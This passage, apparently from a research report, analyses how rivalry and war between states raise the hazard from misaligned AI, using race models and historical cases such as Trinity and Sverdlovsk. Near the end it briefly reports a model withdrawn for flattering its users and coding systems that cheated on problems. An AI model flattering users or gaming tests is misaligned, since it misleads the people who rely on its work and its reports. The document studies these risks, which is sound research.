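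Other evidence could help separate the effects of racing from the direct effects of conflict. Racing should begin during rivalry, before any fighting, and developers should do less testing or less safety research as a result. Wider powers for AI and hidden failures should appear mainly where the fighting is, including in countries that buy all their AI from abroad. Researchers could also run the same AI model in simulated peace and simulated war. If it behaved worse in the simulated war, less careful training could not be the reason, and a hazard equation would need a direct term for conflict as well as one for racing.

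There are no catastrophes from misaligned AI to count, so researchers would have to count smaller failures. War distorts that count because armies keep their accidents secret and monitors leave. Reported failures could therefore fall during a war even as the risk rose.

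## How much each model says conflict raises the hazard

The models measure danger in different units. The one-shot models give the probability that a race ends in disaster, the evolutionary model gives the share of time that developers spend cutting corners, and Gan's model gives a hazard for each month. Cumulative hazard puts them on one scale. A probability of disaster P corresponds to

H = −ln(1 − P),

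so a 50 percent chance of disaster is an H of 0.69 and a 75 percent chance is 1.39. The conversions below are new arithmetic on the published formulas and figures, not results that the papers report, and they inherit every assumption of the models.

### What doubling enmity does in a single race

When no team knows anyone's capability, the chance of avoiding disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' race is μ/(en), where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. The cumulative hazard is therefore

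H = ln(en/μ)

once en exceeds μ, and zero below that. Above the threshold, doubling enmity always adds ln 2, or 0.69, to H. In other words, it halves the chance of getting through the race safely.

That does not mean that it doubles the hazard. With two teams, an increase in enmity from 0.5 to 1 has these effects:

| μ | H at enmity 0.5 | H at enmity 1 | H multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 7.6 |
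| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 1.3 |

Conflict adds the same amount of hazard in every row, so it multiplies the hazard most where the race was safest to begin with. It doubles the hazard in the middle row, but applying that multiple to the other two rows would give badly wrong forecasts.

What the teams know about each other changes the shape as well as the level. With two teams and μ = 1, the cumulative hazards are:

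| What teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Their own capability | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1.10 |

In the bottom row, H stays between 1 and about 1.1 times enmity from zero upward, so doubling enmity roughly doubles the hazard. In the middle row, most of the hazard is already present when enmity is 0.5, and doubling it to 1 adds only 0.29.

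Luck reduces the effect of decisiveness more than the effect of enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive an equilibrium for two states that know nothing about capabilities, in which H = ln(2ηD/μ) above the threshold. Here η is enmity, and D rises towards 1 as the race becomes more decisive. Doubling enmity still adds 0.69 to H. Doubling m, the model's decisiveness parameter, from 5 to 10 adds only 0.16, and then making the race perfectly decisive adds another 0.15. But if the two states are equally capable and both know it, H is ln(mη/2), so doubling m adds as much as doubling enmity.

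### Steps and ceilings

In Stafford and colleagues' model of a race over time, the hazard jumps when enmity crosses a boundary at which one state changes its behaviour. In their main example, where full deployment carries a 25 percent chance of disaster, the hazard H rises eightfold, from 0.04 at an enmity of 0.25 to 0.31 at an enmity of 0.5. Raising enmity from 0.5 to almost 1 adds nothing, so even a bitter war between states already at 0.5 would do no further harm through racing. A much smaller quarrel that took two states from 0.45 to 0.5 would nearly triple the hazard.

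The evolutionary model also has a step. In Han and colleagues' race, developers copy whoever earns more, and β measures how strongly earnings guide them. Suppose that unsafe development has a 70 percent chance of ruining a project and makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and that developers care about their rival's winnings as described earlier. Safety then gives way to corner-cutting at an enmity of about 0.76. With a population of 100 that is always either all safe or all unsafe, and a prize of 100 per development step, the cumulative hazard for each project is:

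| Strength of imitation, β | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 0.0004 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

When imitation is strong, the hazard rises in a sharp step as enmity increases. Weak imitation smooths the step because developers often copy the less successful rule, which raises the hazard in peace and lowers it in war. If β, the strength of imitation, is zero, enmity has no effect. Fernández Domingos and Han could match their participants' behaviour only with weak imitation, which favours the flatter rows, although their game had different payoffs.

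In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, H rises with enmity and then levels off. For three labs, H is 0.13 without enmity, 0.67 at an enmity of 0.5, 1.39 at 0.75, and 1.68 from 0.9 to 1. It stops rising at 0.9 because by that point the labs already put all the compute they can into research.

How soon labs reach that ceiling depends on how fast AI could advance. If the takeoff period lasted 9 or 12 months at full speed instead of 18, Gan finds that labs would hit the ceiling at the ordinary level of decisiveness, because each month would be so dangerous that going faster would avoid a lot of risk. A war that made the contest fiercer could not make them go any faster, at least until somebody built more data centres.

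Conflict can also raise the hazard by stopping labs from sharing their findings. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the whole hazard that its research added. The labs would then slow to the pace of a common rule, with an H of 0.06. Real publication is slower and less complete, and published findings also help foreign rivals. Still, a war would probably end whatever openness existed between the two sides, and in the extreme case that would raise H from 0.06 to 1.39 even if enmity did not change.

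### Where fear turns the curve down

Some models predict that the hazard rises and then falls. The fall comes as the technology gets more dangerous, however, and not as relations get worse. In Stafford and colleagues' example, enmity decides how dangerous deployment must be before states hold back:

| Danger of full deployment | H at enmity 0.3 | H at enmity 0.6 | H multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
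| 10% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 18% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 8.2 |
| 32% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.2 |

Conflict matters most in the middle of the range, where the moderate rivals hold back and the hostile ones don't.

War might also make each deployment more dangerous, for example by leaving less time for testing. But at an enmity of 0.6, raising the danger from 25 to 32 percent would lower H from 0.31 to 0.12, because the lagging state would stop taking the risk. H would fall this way only if both governments knew about the added danger.

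Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar cutoff. Two firms can agree to keep pace with safety research only if the hazard from racing is above it. In the earlier example, making each side's own progress more valuable raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 a year. If the hazard from racing is 0.6 a year, that change would rule out mutual restraint and raise the actual hazard from zero to 0.6. If it is 0.4, the change would make no difference, because both sides would have raced anyway.

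Tan's model has no downturn, because the shared harm of a catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy. Tan also expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything. In this model, conflict brings deployment forward but does not directly make it more dangerous. If AGI is aligned with probability 0.8, deploying it adds −ln(0.8), or 0.22, to H, whichever year that happens. Deploying a year early does lasting harm only if the extra year would have improved those odds. If it would have raised them to 0.85, deploying early adds 0.06 to H.

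### The shapes side by side

| Model | What conflict changes | How cumulative hazard responds | When conflict has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot race, capabilities unknown | Enmity, e | Zero up to a threshold, then ln(en/μ) | en stays at or below μ |
| One-shot race, own capability known | Enmity | Rises from a level above zero | Never |
| One-shot race, all capabilities public | Enmity | Nearly a straight line in the two-team example, then logarithmic once e passes μ | Never |
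| One-shot race with luck, capabilities unknown | Enmity, η, and decisiveness, m | Zero up to a threshold, then logarithmic in enmity and levelling off in decisiveness | 2ηD stays at or below μ |
| Race over time with a leader and a laggard | Enmity | Jumps at boundaries and is flat between them | Enmity crosses no boundary, or every kind of deployment is too dangerous to try |
| Imitation among developers, with enmity added | Enmity | A step, smoother when imitation is weak | The risk of unsafe development is below 1 − 1/s or above 1 − 1/(3s), or β is zero |
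| Calibrated laboratories | Prize share, decisiveness and number of labs | Rises steeply, then levels off | Research is already at its ceiling, or a common rule or full publication stays in force |
| Race that shared danger can stop | Value of one's own progress and harm from a rival's | Switches between racing and restraint; rises with danger, then can fall to zero | The danger stays on the same side of the cutoffs |
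| Pre-emptive deployment | Loser's share of the prize | Earlier deployment with the same hazard unless safety research loses time | The loser's share is already zero |

The "no effect" column assumes that conflict changes only the quantities in the second column. For instance, a common rule would not stop a war from raising the hazard if the war made governments impatient.

The entries in that column also describe different situations. Enmity may have no effect because states barely mind losing, because speed gains them too little, or because they are already racing as fast as they can. Peace with a rival would do little to lower the risk in any of these cases, but only the last one is dangerous.

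### Risk per race and risk per month

Most of these models give the risk of a whole race, however long it takes. A multi-state model needs a hazard per month or per year, and conflict can change the two by very different amounts. Gan's figures show the gap:

| Decisiveness | Length of race | Cumulative hazard | Average hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 29.4 months | 0.67 | 2.3% |
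| Baseline | 18.0 months | 1.39 | 7.7% |
| Twice the baseline | 14.6 months | 1.68 | 11.5% |

Doubling decisiveness from half the baseline to the baseline multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2.1, but it multiplies the monthly hazard by 3.4 because the race is also shorter. Doubling decisiveness again multiplies the cumulative hazard by 1.2 and the monthly hazard by 1.5. Applying the 3.4 increase to the original race length of 29.4 months would give a cumulative hazard (H) of 2.26 and a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, whereas the model gives 75 percent.

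Measuring risk only up to a fixed deadline exaggerates the effect even more, because it counts a lot of postponed danger as avoided. Solving Gan's equations for the slower race gives an H of only 0.08 in the first 18 months, since most of the danger comes near the end. The chance of catastrophe by month 18 is therefore 8 percent in the slower race, compared with 75 percent in the baseline. Over the whole race, the risks are 49 percent and 75 percent.

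Calculating a hazard from the one-shot models also requires knowing how often races happen. If races begin at random at a rate of f a year and each ends in disaster with probability P, the hazard is f × P. Suppose races happen every 20 years on average in peacetime, each with a 33 percent risk of disaster, and every 10 years under hostility, each with a 50 percent risk. The hazard then triples from about 1.7 to 5 percent a year. The one-shot model explains only the rise in risk per race from 33 to 50 percent.

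### A decade of rivalry and war

With a rate per year in hand, the race channel and the direct effects of conflict fit into one equation:

λ(z) = λ₀ × R(z) + d(z).

Here z is the conflict state (calm, rivalry or war) and λ₀ is the hazard in calm. R(z) is the factor by which racing multiplies that hazard, and d(z) is any hazard that conflict adds by other means, such as putting AI systems in charge of weapons. In calm, R is 1 and d is 0.

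In this illustrative decade, the hazard in calm is 1 percent a year. Rivalry multiplies the hazard by 1.2 and war doubles it. Once a war begins, it lasts until the end of the decade. The example leaves out the direct term for now.

| The decade | Expected H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Calm throughout | 0.100 | 9.5% |
| Calm, with a 2% chance of war each year | 0.109 | 10.3% |
| Rivalry throughout, without war | 0.120 | 11.3% |
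| Rivalry, with a 2% chance of war each year | 0.127 | 12.0% |
| Rivalry, with a 4% chance of war each year | 0.134 | 12.5% |

Ten years of rivalry add 0.02 to the hazard over a calm decade, and the possibility of war adds about 0.009. A year of war adds five times as much as a year of rivalry, but war has only an 18 percent chance of breaking out, and the average decade contains 0.94 years of it.

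War would have to multiply the hazard by about 3.1 to add as much as the rivalry does. If wars lasted a year on average instead of continuing to the end of the decade, the multiple would have to be about 12. A long rivalry can therefore add more risk than a brief war, even if the war is far more dangerous while it lasts. But this result depends on rivalry having some effect. In a model with jumps, ten years of rivalry just below a boundary would add nothing, and war might account for all of the increase.

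The direct term can also make the possibility of war add more risk than the rivalry does. If war also adds one percentage point a year to the hazard through the use of military AI, the possibility of war adds 0.019 to the risk over the calm decade, almost as much as the rivalry. If better alignment methods then cut the calm hazard to 0.1 percent a year but did nothing about the military systems, the rivalry would add only 0.002 and the possibility of war about 0.010.

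### When the combined risk exceeds the sum

The decade with rivalry and a 2 percent yearly chance of war has an H of 0.127. Adding the two separate increases to the calm figure gives slightly more, 0.129, because it double-counts some of the harm when years of war replace years of rivalry. With a 4 percent yearly chance of war, H is 0.134. H exceeds the sum once rivalry raises the yearly chance of war above about 2.5 percent.

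Effects that operate at the same time can combine in a similar way. Suppose that the hazard in calm is 1 percent a year, that racing alone would double it, and that wider powers for AI systems alone would raise it by half. If racing produces more misaligned systems and wider powers make each of them more dangerous, the effects multiply, and the hazard with both is 3 percent. The separate increases of 1 and 0.5 points would give only 2.5 percent. In general, if the effects multiply the calm hazard λ₀ by R and D, the combined increase exceeds the sum of the separate increases by

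λ₀ × (R − 1) × (D − 1).

This is positive if both effects raise the hazard and negative if one lowers it, as in the earlier example of a chip shortage that cancels the harm from racing.

Whether such effects interact depends on how one measures them. Suppose the hazard with both effects were 2.8 percent. That is more than the separate effects would give if added but less than they would give if multiplied, so each effect strengthens the other when measured in percentage points and weakens it when measured in multiples. Percentage points are more useful for deciding what to prevent because they show how much risk a policy would remove.

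On that measure, a rule against racing lowers the hazard more during a war if the effects multiply. Ending the race lowers the hazard from 3 to 1.5 percent with wider powers already in place, and from 2 to 1 percent without them. The shares attributed to the race and the wider powers also add up to more than the whole increase. Conflict raised the hazard by 2 points, but ending the race alone removes 1.5 and withdrawing the wider powers alone removes 1. For the same reason, Gan's split between the contest and the uncounted hazard depends on which is removed first.

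Effects on probability are harder to add when risk is very high, because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use an S-shaped formula to convert a weighted sum of risk factors into a score between 0 and 1. They point out that two factors can have a positive interaction in the sum without having one in the score. For example, suppose two factors each add 1 to the sum, and their combination adds a further 0.2. If the sum starts at −4, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.05 with one factor and to 0.14 with both, a much larger rise than the two separate rises combined. If the sum starts at 0, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.73 with one factor and to 0.90 with both, a smaller rise than the two combined. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the formula has no empirical basis, but the same ceiling limits any probability. Cumulative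 hazard has no such ceiling, which is one reason to add the effects as hazards and convert the total to a probability at the end.

War can also greatly raise the hazard by disabling safeguards that seem independent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that separate protections may fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions. Suppose that a dangerous system causes a catastrophe only if two safeguards both fail, and that each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time. If a war adds a 5 percent chance of disabling both by cutting communications they share, both fail about 6 percent of the time. The hazard is then about six times as high, although each safeguard's own failure rate has risen only to 14.5 percent.

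### When AI progress causes the conflict

AI progress may also cause conflict, a possibility the arithmetic so far has left out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each conclude that they would win. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that AI progress would lead to war. An attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme, and the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons.

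Even mild feedback between tension and AI development makes a simple multiplier misleading. Suppose that every 10 percent rise in tension speeds up AI development by 5 percent, and every 10 percent rise in that speed raises tension by 4 percent. If a border crisis raises tension by 10 percent, AI development speeds up by 5 percent, which raises tension by another 2 percent, and so on. In the end, tension is up by 12.5 percent and the speed of AI development by 6.25 percent. A multiplier that counted only the first rise in tension would miss a fifth of the effect. A rule that slowed AI development would also ease tension, a benefit that the race models leave out.

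Faster AI progress could also lower tension between states, in which case the feedback would dampen the original shock. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows that AI might promote peace through economic growth, better monitoring of arms control and more credible commitments.

The danger of a race could itself make the race faster, even if relations between states don't change. Tan cites a finding by the economists Growiec and Prettner that people who face a higher existential risk become more impatient and invest less in reducing it. In Gan's model, each percentage point added to the monthly discount rate raises the value a month of delay must have for three racing labs to accept it by three points.

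The timing of a war matters even more than the size of the feedback. In Gan's baseline, H is about 1.04 over the last three months of the race and about 0.07 over a typical three months before that. A three-month war that doubled the hazard would add 0.23 to H on average if it were equally likely at any time. If the approach of superintelligence provoked a war, the war would fall near the end and add about 1.04, more than four times as much. Using an average multiplier would therefore give the wrong total, even if the multiplier were the right size in each month.

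Such a war could also lower the hazard. If it destroyed every advanced AI programme three months before the end of the race, it would remove most of the remaining danger, at least until someone rebuilt them. But a side whose programmes survived could continue, perhaps faster, after the other side's were destroyed.

The wider strategic competition between the United States and China could make both war and careless AI development more likely, even if neither affected the other. According to the summary of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the race for AGI is likely to intensify amid that competition. Suppose that half of all years are tense and that war has no effect on the AI hazard. The hazard is 3 percent in a tense year and 1 percent in a calm one, and the chance of war is 5 percent in a tense year and 1 percent in a calm one. The average hazard is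 then 2.7 percent in years of war and 2.0 percent in other years, because most wars happen in tense years. A researcher who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that war multiplies the hazard by 1.35.

In that example, a ceasefire would not make AI safer, but an end to the wider competition would cut the hazard in tense years by two thirds. To tell the cases apart, a model has to let AI progress change the rates of movement between calm, rivalry and war, and let the wider competition affect both those rates and the hazard. It would then need data on how developers behaved before a conflict as well as during it, because a conflict cannot have caused a gap that existed before it began.

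## Safety in past races between states and between scientists

Nobody has a before-and-after record of that kind for advanced AI, but states have raced for dangerous technologies before. The Manhattan Project, which developed the first atomic bombs during World War II, grew out of a fear that Germany would build them first. Its scientists also had to ask whether their bomb might kill everyone.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

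In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller were studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a larger fusion explosion. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Teller noticed that the heat might also make nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans fuse, starting a reaction that could spread around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the race models' terms, Compton's enmity was below 1 even in the middle of the war.

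The physicists checked the calculations immediately. A fire in the air can spread only if fusing nitrogen releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it. Hot electrons radiate energy, and because air is transparent, most of it escapes instead of heating the next layer. Ord reports that the new calculations convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible. It had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic. In a 1991 interview that appears in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, recalled that Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski work on the problem at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory.

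Three scientists wrote the best-known written version in August 1946, 13 months after the first test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes its conclusion that energy losses to radiation always outweigh the gains. The scientists deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts and still found a margin of safety, which narrowed only at temperatures that would have required far bigger bombs than anyone was then planning. Even so, they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

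The project tested its first bomb, Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Accounts differ on how worried the physicists still were. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged the government to delay, but Ord's history mentions no such request. Stafford and colleagues say that the physicists remained worried until the test. In October, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. But Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to emphasize the earlier doubts.

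Trinity is therefore a weaker example of safety losing to speed than it seems. The check needed only a few physicists, and there is no sign that it delayed the bomb, so the project faced little of the trade-off the models assume. Wartime secrecy did rule out outside review, as Ord points out, and he adds that the scientists, who wanted the bomb for their country, were prone to wishful thinking. The project could still have kept the work secret and asked a second team to study the problem independently, or a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead.

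Ord bases his case for more checks on a mistake that American scientists made in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of 5 megatons, assuming that one form of lithium in its fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other form, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted. The comparison isn't exact, because predicting a bomb's force requires getting every important reaction right, whereas the ignition calculation had only to show that energy losses exceeded gains under pessimistic assumptions. But overlooking a reaction could have undermined that calculation too, and the Castle Bravo team made this mistake despite having more time and knowing more about fusion than the earlier team.

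### After Germany surrendered

Germany surrendered about two months before the Trinity test, but work on the bomb did not slow down. Fear of a German bomb may explain why the project started, but it can't fully explain why it continued. Albert Einstein, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to support atomic research, said in a remark published in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build and test the bomb partly to fear of a German bomb, although that fear had gone by the time of the test.

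The Manhattan Project aimed to build the bomb before Germany did, but Ord mentions a second deadline, which was to build it before the war ended by other means. That deadline remained after Germany surrendered because Japan was still fighting. In Gan's model, this would be a rise in impatience, not in the prize for beating a rival. The difference matters for policy because a treaty between rivals does nothing about a deadline that one side has set for itself. Work may instead have continued after the surrender because of the momentum of a huge project or a wish to be ahead of the Soviet Union, and the order of events alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

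The project also shows how much a war can raise spending. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million on atomic research in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, or 120 times as much. This increase is hard to reconcile with the one-shot models' assumption that technology races are too short for budgets to change much. Much of the money went to speeding up the work without skipping steps. The project pursued nearly every way to build a bomb at once instead of choosing the most promising one, and two very different designs were ready within three days of each other. A wartime AI project might likewise speed up without doing less safety work on each system, though safety knowledge would still have fewer months to accumulate.

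### Soviet missiles and satellites

False beliefs about a rival can drive a race. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership hoped the United States would decide it was too far behind to compete. Instead, the United States responded by quickly building up its own arsenal. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

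Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities. It is an imperfect example, because by their own figures the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and so built over 95 percent of them after learning that it was ahead. Some of those may have come from programmes that began under the false belief, since weapons take years to build, but correcting the error didn't end the build-up.

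In the same month as Khrushchev's boast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. This time the United States had underestimated its rival. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme, and its Vanguard project had suffered delays. After Sputnik, he made speed a priority again. An American launch failed that December, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958.

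The missiles were secret and Sputnik was public, but in both cases the United States believed it was behind and sped up. This only loosely fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a capable, hostile laggard takes more risks, because neither case includes evidence that anyone cut safety. A country can build more missiles without building them carelessly, and a failed satellite launch mostly hurts the country that tried it.

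The United States' control of its nuclear weapons shows a clearer trade-off between safety and strength. Stafford and colleagues describe how Eisenhower authorised commanders in Europe to use them if the Soviet Union invaded, in case an order from Washington couldn't get through. Eisenhower knew that this made it easier for a subordinate to start a nuclear war by mistake. Rivalry made the weapons more dangerous by loosening control over them, rather than by hurrying the invention of new ones. The closest parallel in AI is a government that gives a military AI system wider powers so that it can respond faster.

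### A leak from a secret programme

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who misprint the year as 1982, put the deaths at more than 100, though other counts are lower. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times. The weapons programme operated in closed cities, which most maps omitted and ordinary Soviet citizens couldn't enter, so outsiders had little chance to spot unsafe practices or learn from accidents.

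It is less clear whether a race caused the failure. The United States had given up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, ten years before the leak. Soviet officials may not have believed this, in which case they were racing a rival that had already stopped, much as the United States did over missiles. But secrecy could have made the laboratories unsafe even without a rival, by protecting their managers from criticism. Laboratories outside weapons programmes also leak. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the 1977–1978 influenza epidemic probably began with a virus from a research laboratory.

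The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk supports the race models in which the loser's system is also dangerous, because anthrax could escape whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead.

### The trouble with famous cases

Writers on technology races return to these episodes because they are dramatic and suit the argument. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private capabilities. To show secrecy preventing a race, they use South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to follow. Starting from South Africa rather than Sverdlovsk would lead someone to view secrecy more favorably.

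A fair sample of past races would include the secret programmes where nothing went wrong, but little evidence of them remains. It also can't include the worst outcome, because nobody would be left to study it. The Trinity nuclear test could only be studied afterwards if it didn't ignite the atmosphere, so its success is weak evidence of how well the physicists managed that risk.

Nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project in peacetime. Perhaps the nearest comparison is from 1999, when physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York faced public fears that a new particle collider might destroy the planet. The laboratory commissioned a review of the possible disasters and published it. The Trinity calculations did not get that kind of scrutiny. But the two cases are half a century apart, and Brookhaven was also responding to public fears, which a secret bomb project could not have faced.

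A few more cases wouldn't settle the question. Suppose researchers found ten wartime programmes and ten peacetime ones, with serious accidents in four of the wartime programmes and two of the peacetime ones. If war made no difference to the risk of serious accidents, a gap at least that large in one direction or the other would still appear by chance about 63 percent of the time.

### A measured effect of competition

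There are many more races between scientists to compare. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that calculates or checks how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. These measures of quality don't depend on how important the protein is.

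Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each of 20,434 newly solved protein structures would attract, using features that scientists could see before they started, such as the type of protein and the species it came from. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

In ordinary laboratories, the most promising structures were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race between teams. Teams finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, but the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations when the same senior scientist worked on both the most promising structures and less promising ones.

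Important proteins may also be harder to solve, which could explain the gap in quality, but controlling for protein size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. A stronger test compares ordinary laboratories with government-funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups cared less about being first, and published only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. Quality fell by 0.4 standard deviations more from the least to the most promising structures in the ordinary laboratories than in the government-funded groups. Hill and Stein treat this as a conservative estimate of the effect of competition, since the less competitive groups may have raced a little too.

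In a survey experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some at random that a competitor was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. The second group expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the first, but planned only 3.4 percent less checking. They planned larger cuts, of 5 to 10 percent, to repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Answers from 8,237 researchers across several sciences mostly showed effects in the same direction. These answers describe intentions, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

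In Hill and Stein's theory, a more valuable project encourages haste only by attracting more competitors. The project's value cancels out of the decision about how long to spend on it, as in Han and colleagues' evolutionary model. If the same is true of AI, a war that made AI more valuable would do most harm by bringing in new programmes. It would do less harm if every capable state was already racing.

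### The shape of the response

The competitive and less competitive groups did work of similar quality on the least promising proteins, and the gap between them widened as the proteins became more important. The gap seems to grow gradually rather than appear suddenly at one level of importance. But if each laboratory suddenly starts cutting corners at a different level, averages over thousands of structures could hide those sudden changes.

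Competition can't keep speeding up work at the rate Hill and Stein measured. They compared human proteins with those of other species, because human proteins attract more competition for reasons that they argue have little to do with quality. An increase of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of a race cut the time a structure took by about two months and its quality by 0.2 standard deviations. If the effect were linear, going from no chance of a race to certainty would cut the time by about five years, but the average structure takes less than two. So either the effect levels off or human proteins differ in some other way that exaggerates it. Hill and Stein warn that this extrapolation goes far outside their data. A forecaster could make the same error by scaling up the effect of a small rise in tension to predict the effect of a war.

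### What biologists can't reveal about states

Losing a race harms a biologist much less than it might harm a state. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who came second were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish and that the races were not winner-take-all. In race-model terms, enmity is low, and it doesn't change as it would between states if peace gave way to war. Hill and Stein's theory predicts more haste when the gap between first and second place is wider, but the protein data don't test this directly.

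Mistakes also do less harm in biology. Later teams often solve the same protein structure again, and Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats recover about three quarters of the lost quality, at a cost of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A government that lost control of a powerful AI system might not get a second attempt. It might therefore take more care than a biologist who can expect somebody to correct the work, but only if it believed the danger was real.

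Hill and Stein also list three conditions for the same pattern to appear elsewhere: competitors agree on which projects are promising, losing hurts them, and quality comes from steady effort. AI developers clearly meet the first two, but it is doubtful that the third holds for alignment. Extra months of testing should find more faults. If making AI safe depends on an idea nobody has had yet, though, a slower race would help only by giving someone more time to have it.

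## Signs of the mechanism in AI development since 2025

If the race channel works as the models describe, a sharp rise in hostility between states should change how AI developers behave. The models point to four changes:

| Prediction | Measure | Who holds the data | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gets a smaller share of resources | Safety's share of research computing and technical staff | The companies | The share holds steady or rises |
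| Developers test for less time | Days from the end of training to release, and days that outside testers get | The companies; their published system cards often give outside testing times | Testing gets no shorter than the earlier trend would predict |
| Safety rules come to depend on what rivals do | The dated text of each company's policy | Anyone, since the policies are public | Rules stay unconditional, or companies keep to them when rivals don't |
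| These effects are larger where the race is close | The size of each change, set against the gap between the leading models | Public test scores cover released models; only the companies can test the rest | A developer far ahead changes as much as one in a close race |

Safety's share of computing power, the first measure, can fall while safety research grows. A developer that doubles its computing power and cuts safety's share by a quarter can still do 50 percent more safety research. The harm from a lower share may also be modest. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Under these assumptions, halving the share from 5 to 2.5 percent slows safety learning by about 15 percent.

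Governments could collect the missing figures, but they may not share them. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies will know how the US government vets new models. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on published policies, release dates and news reports.

### Shorter tests and conditional rules

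Testing times seem to have shortened by 2025. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Brundage notes that system cards typically describe a few days to a few weeks of outside testing, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023.

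Brundage argues that if companies had become better at testing, they would also fix more of the known faults before release. He points to a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered its users, and to coding systems that cheated on problems. A few examples can't show that companies were missing a larger share of faults, because more people were using the models and could find them. The AI powers were not at war with each other during those two years, so commercial competition is the simpler explanation.

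There is less evidence about the share of staff who work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a report that the US government's dismissals of probationary employees in early 2025 included most of its AI staff, some of whom worked on safety. But the dismissals targeted probationary employees across the whole government, so they may have had nothing to do with a race.

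The companies' written rules give the best evidence for the race channel. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, covers severe harm from malicious users and misaligned models. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

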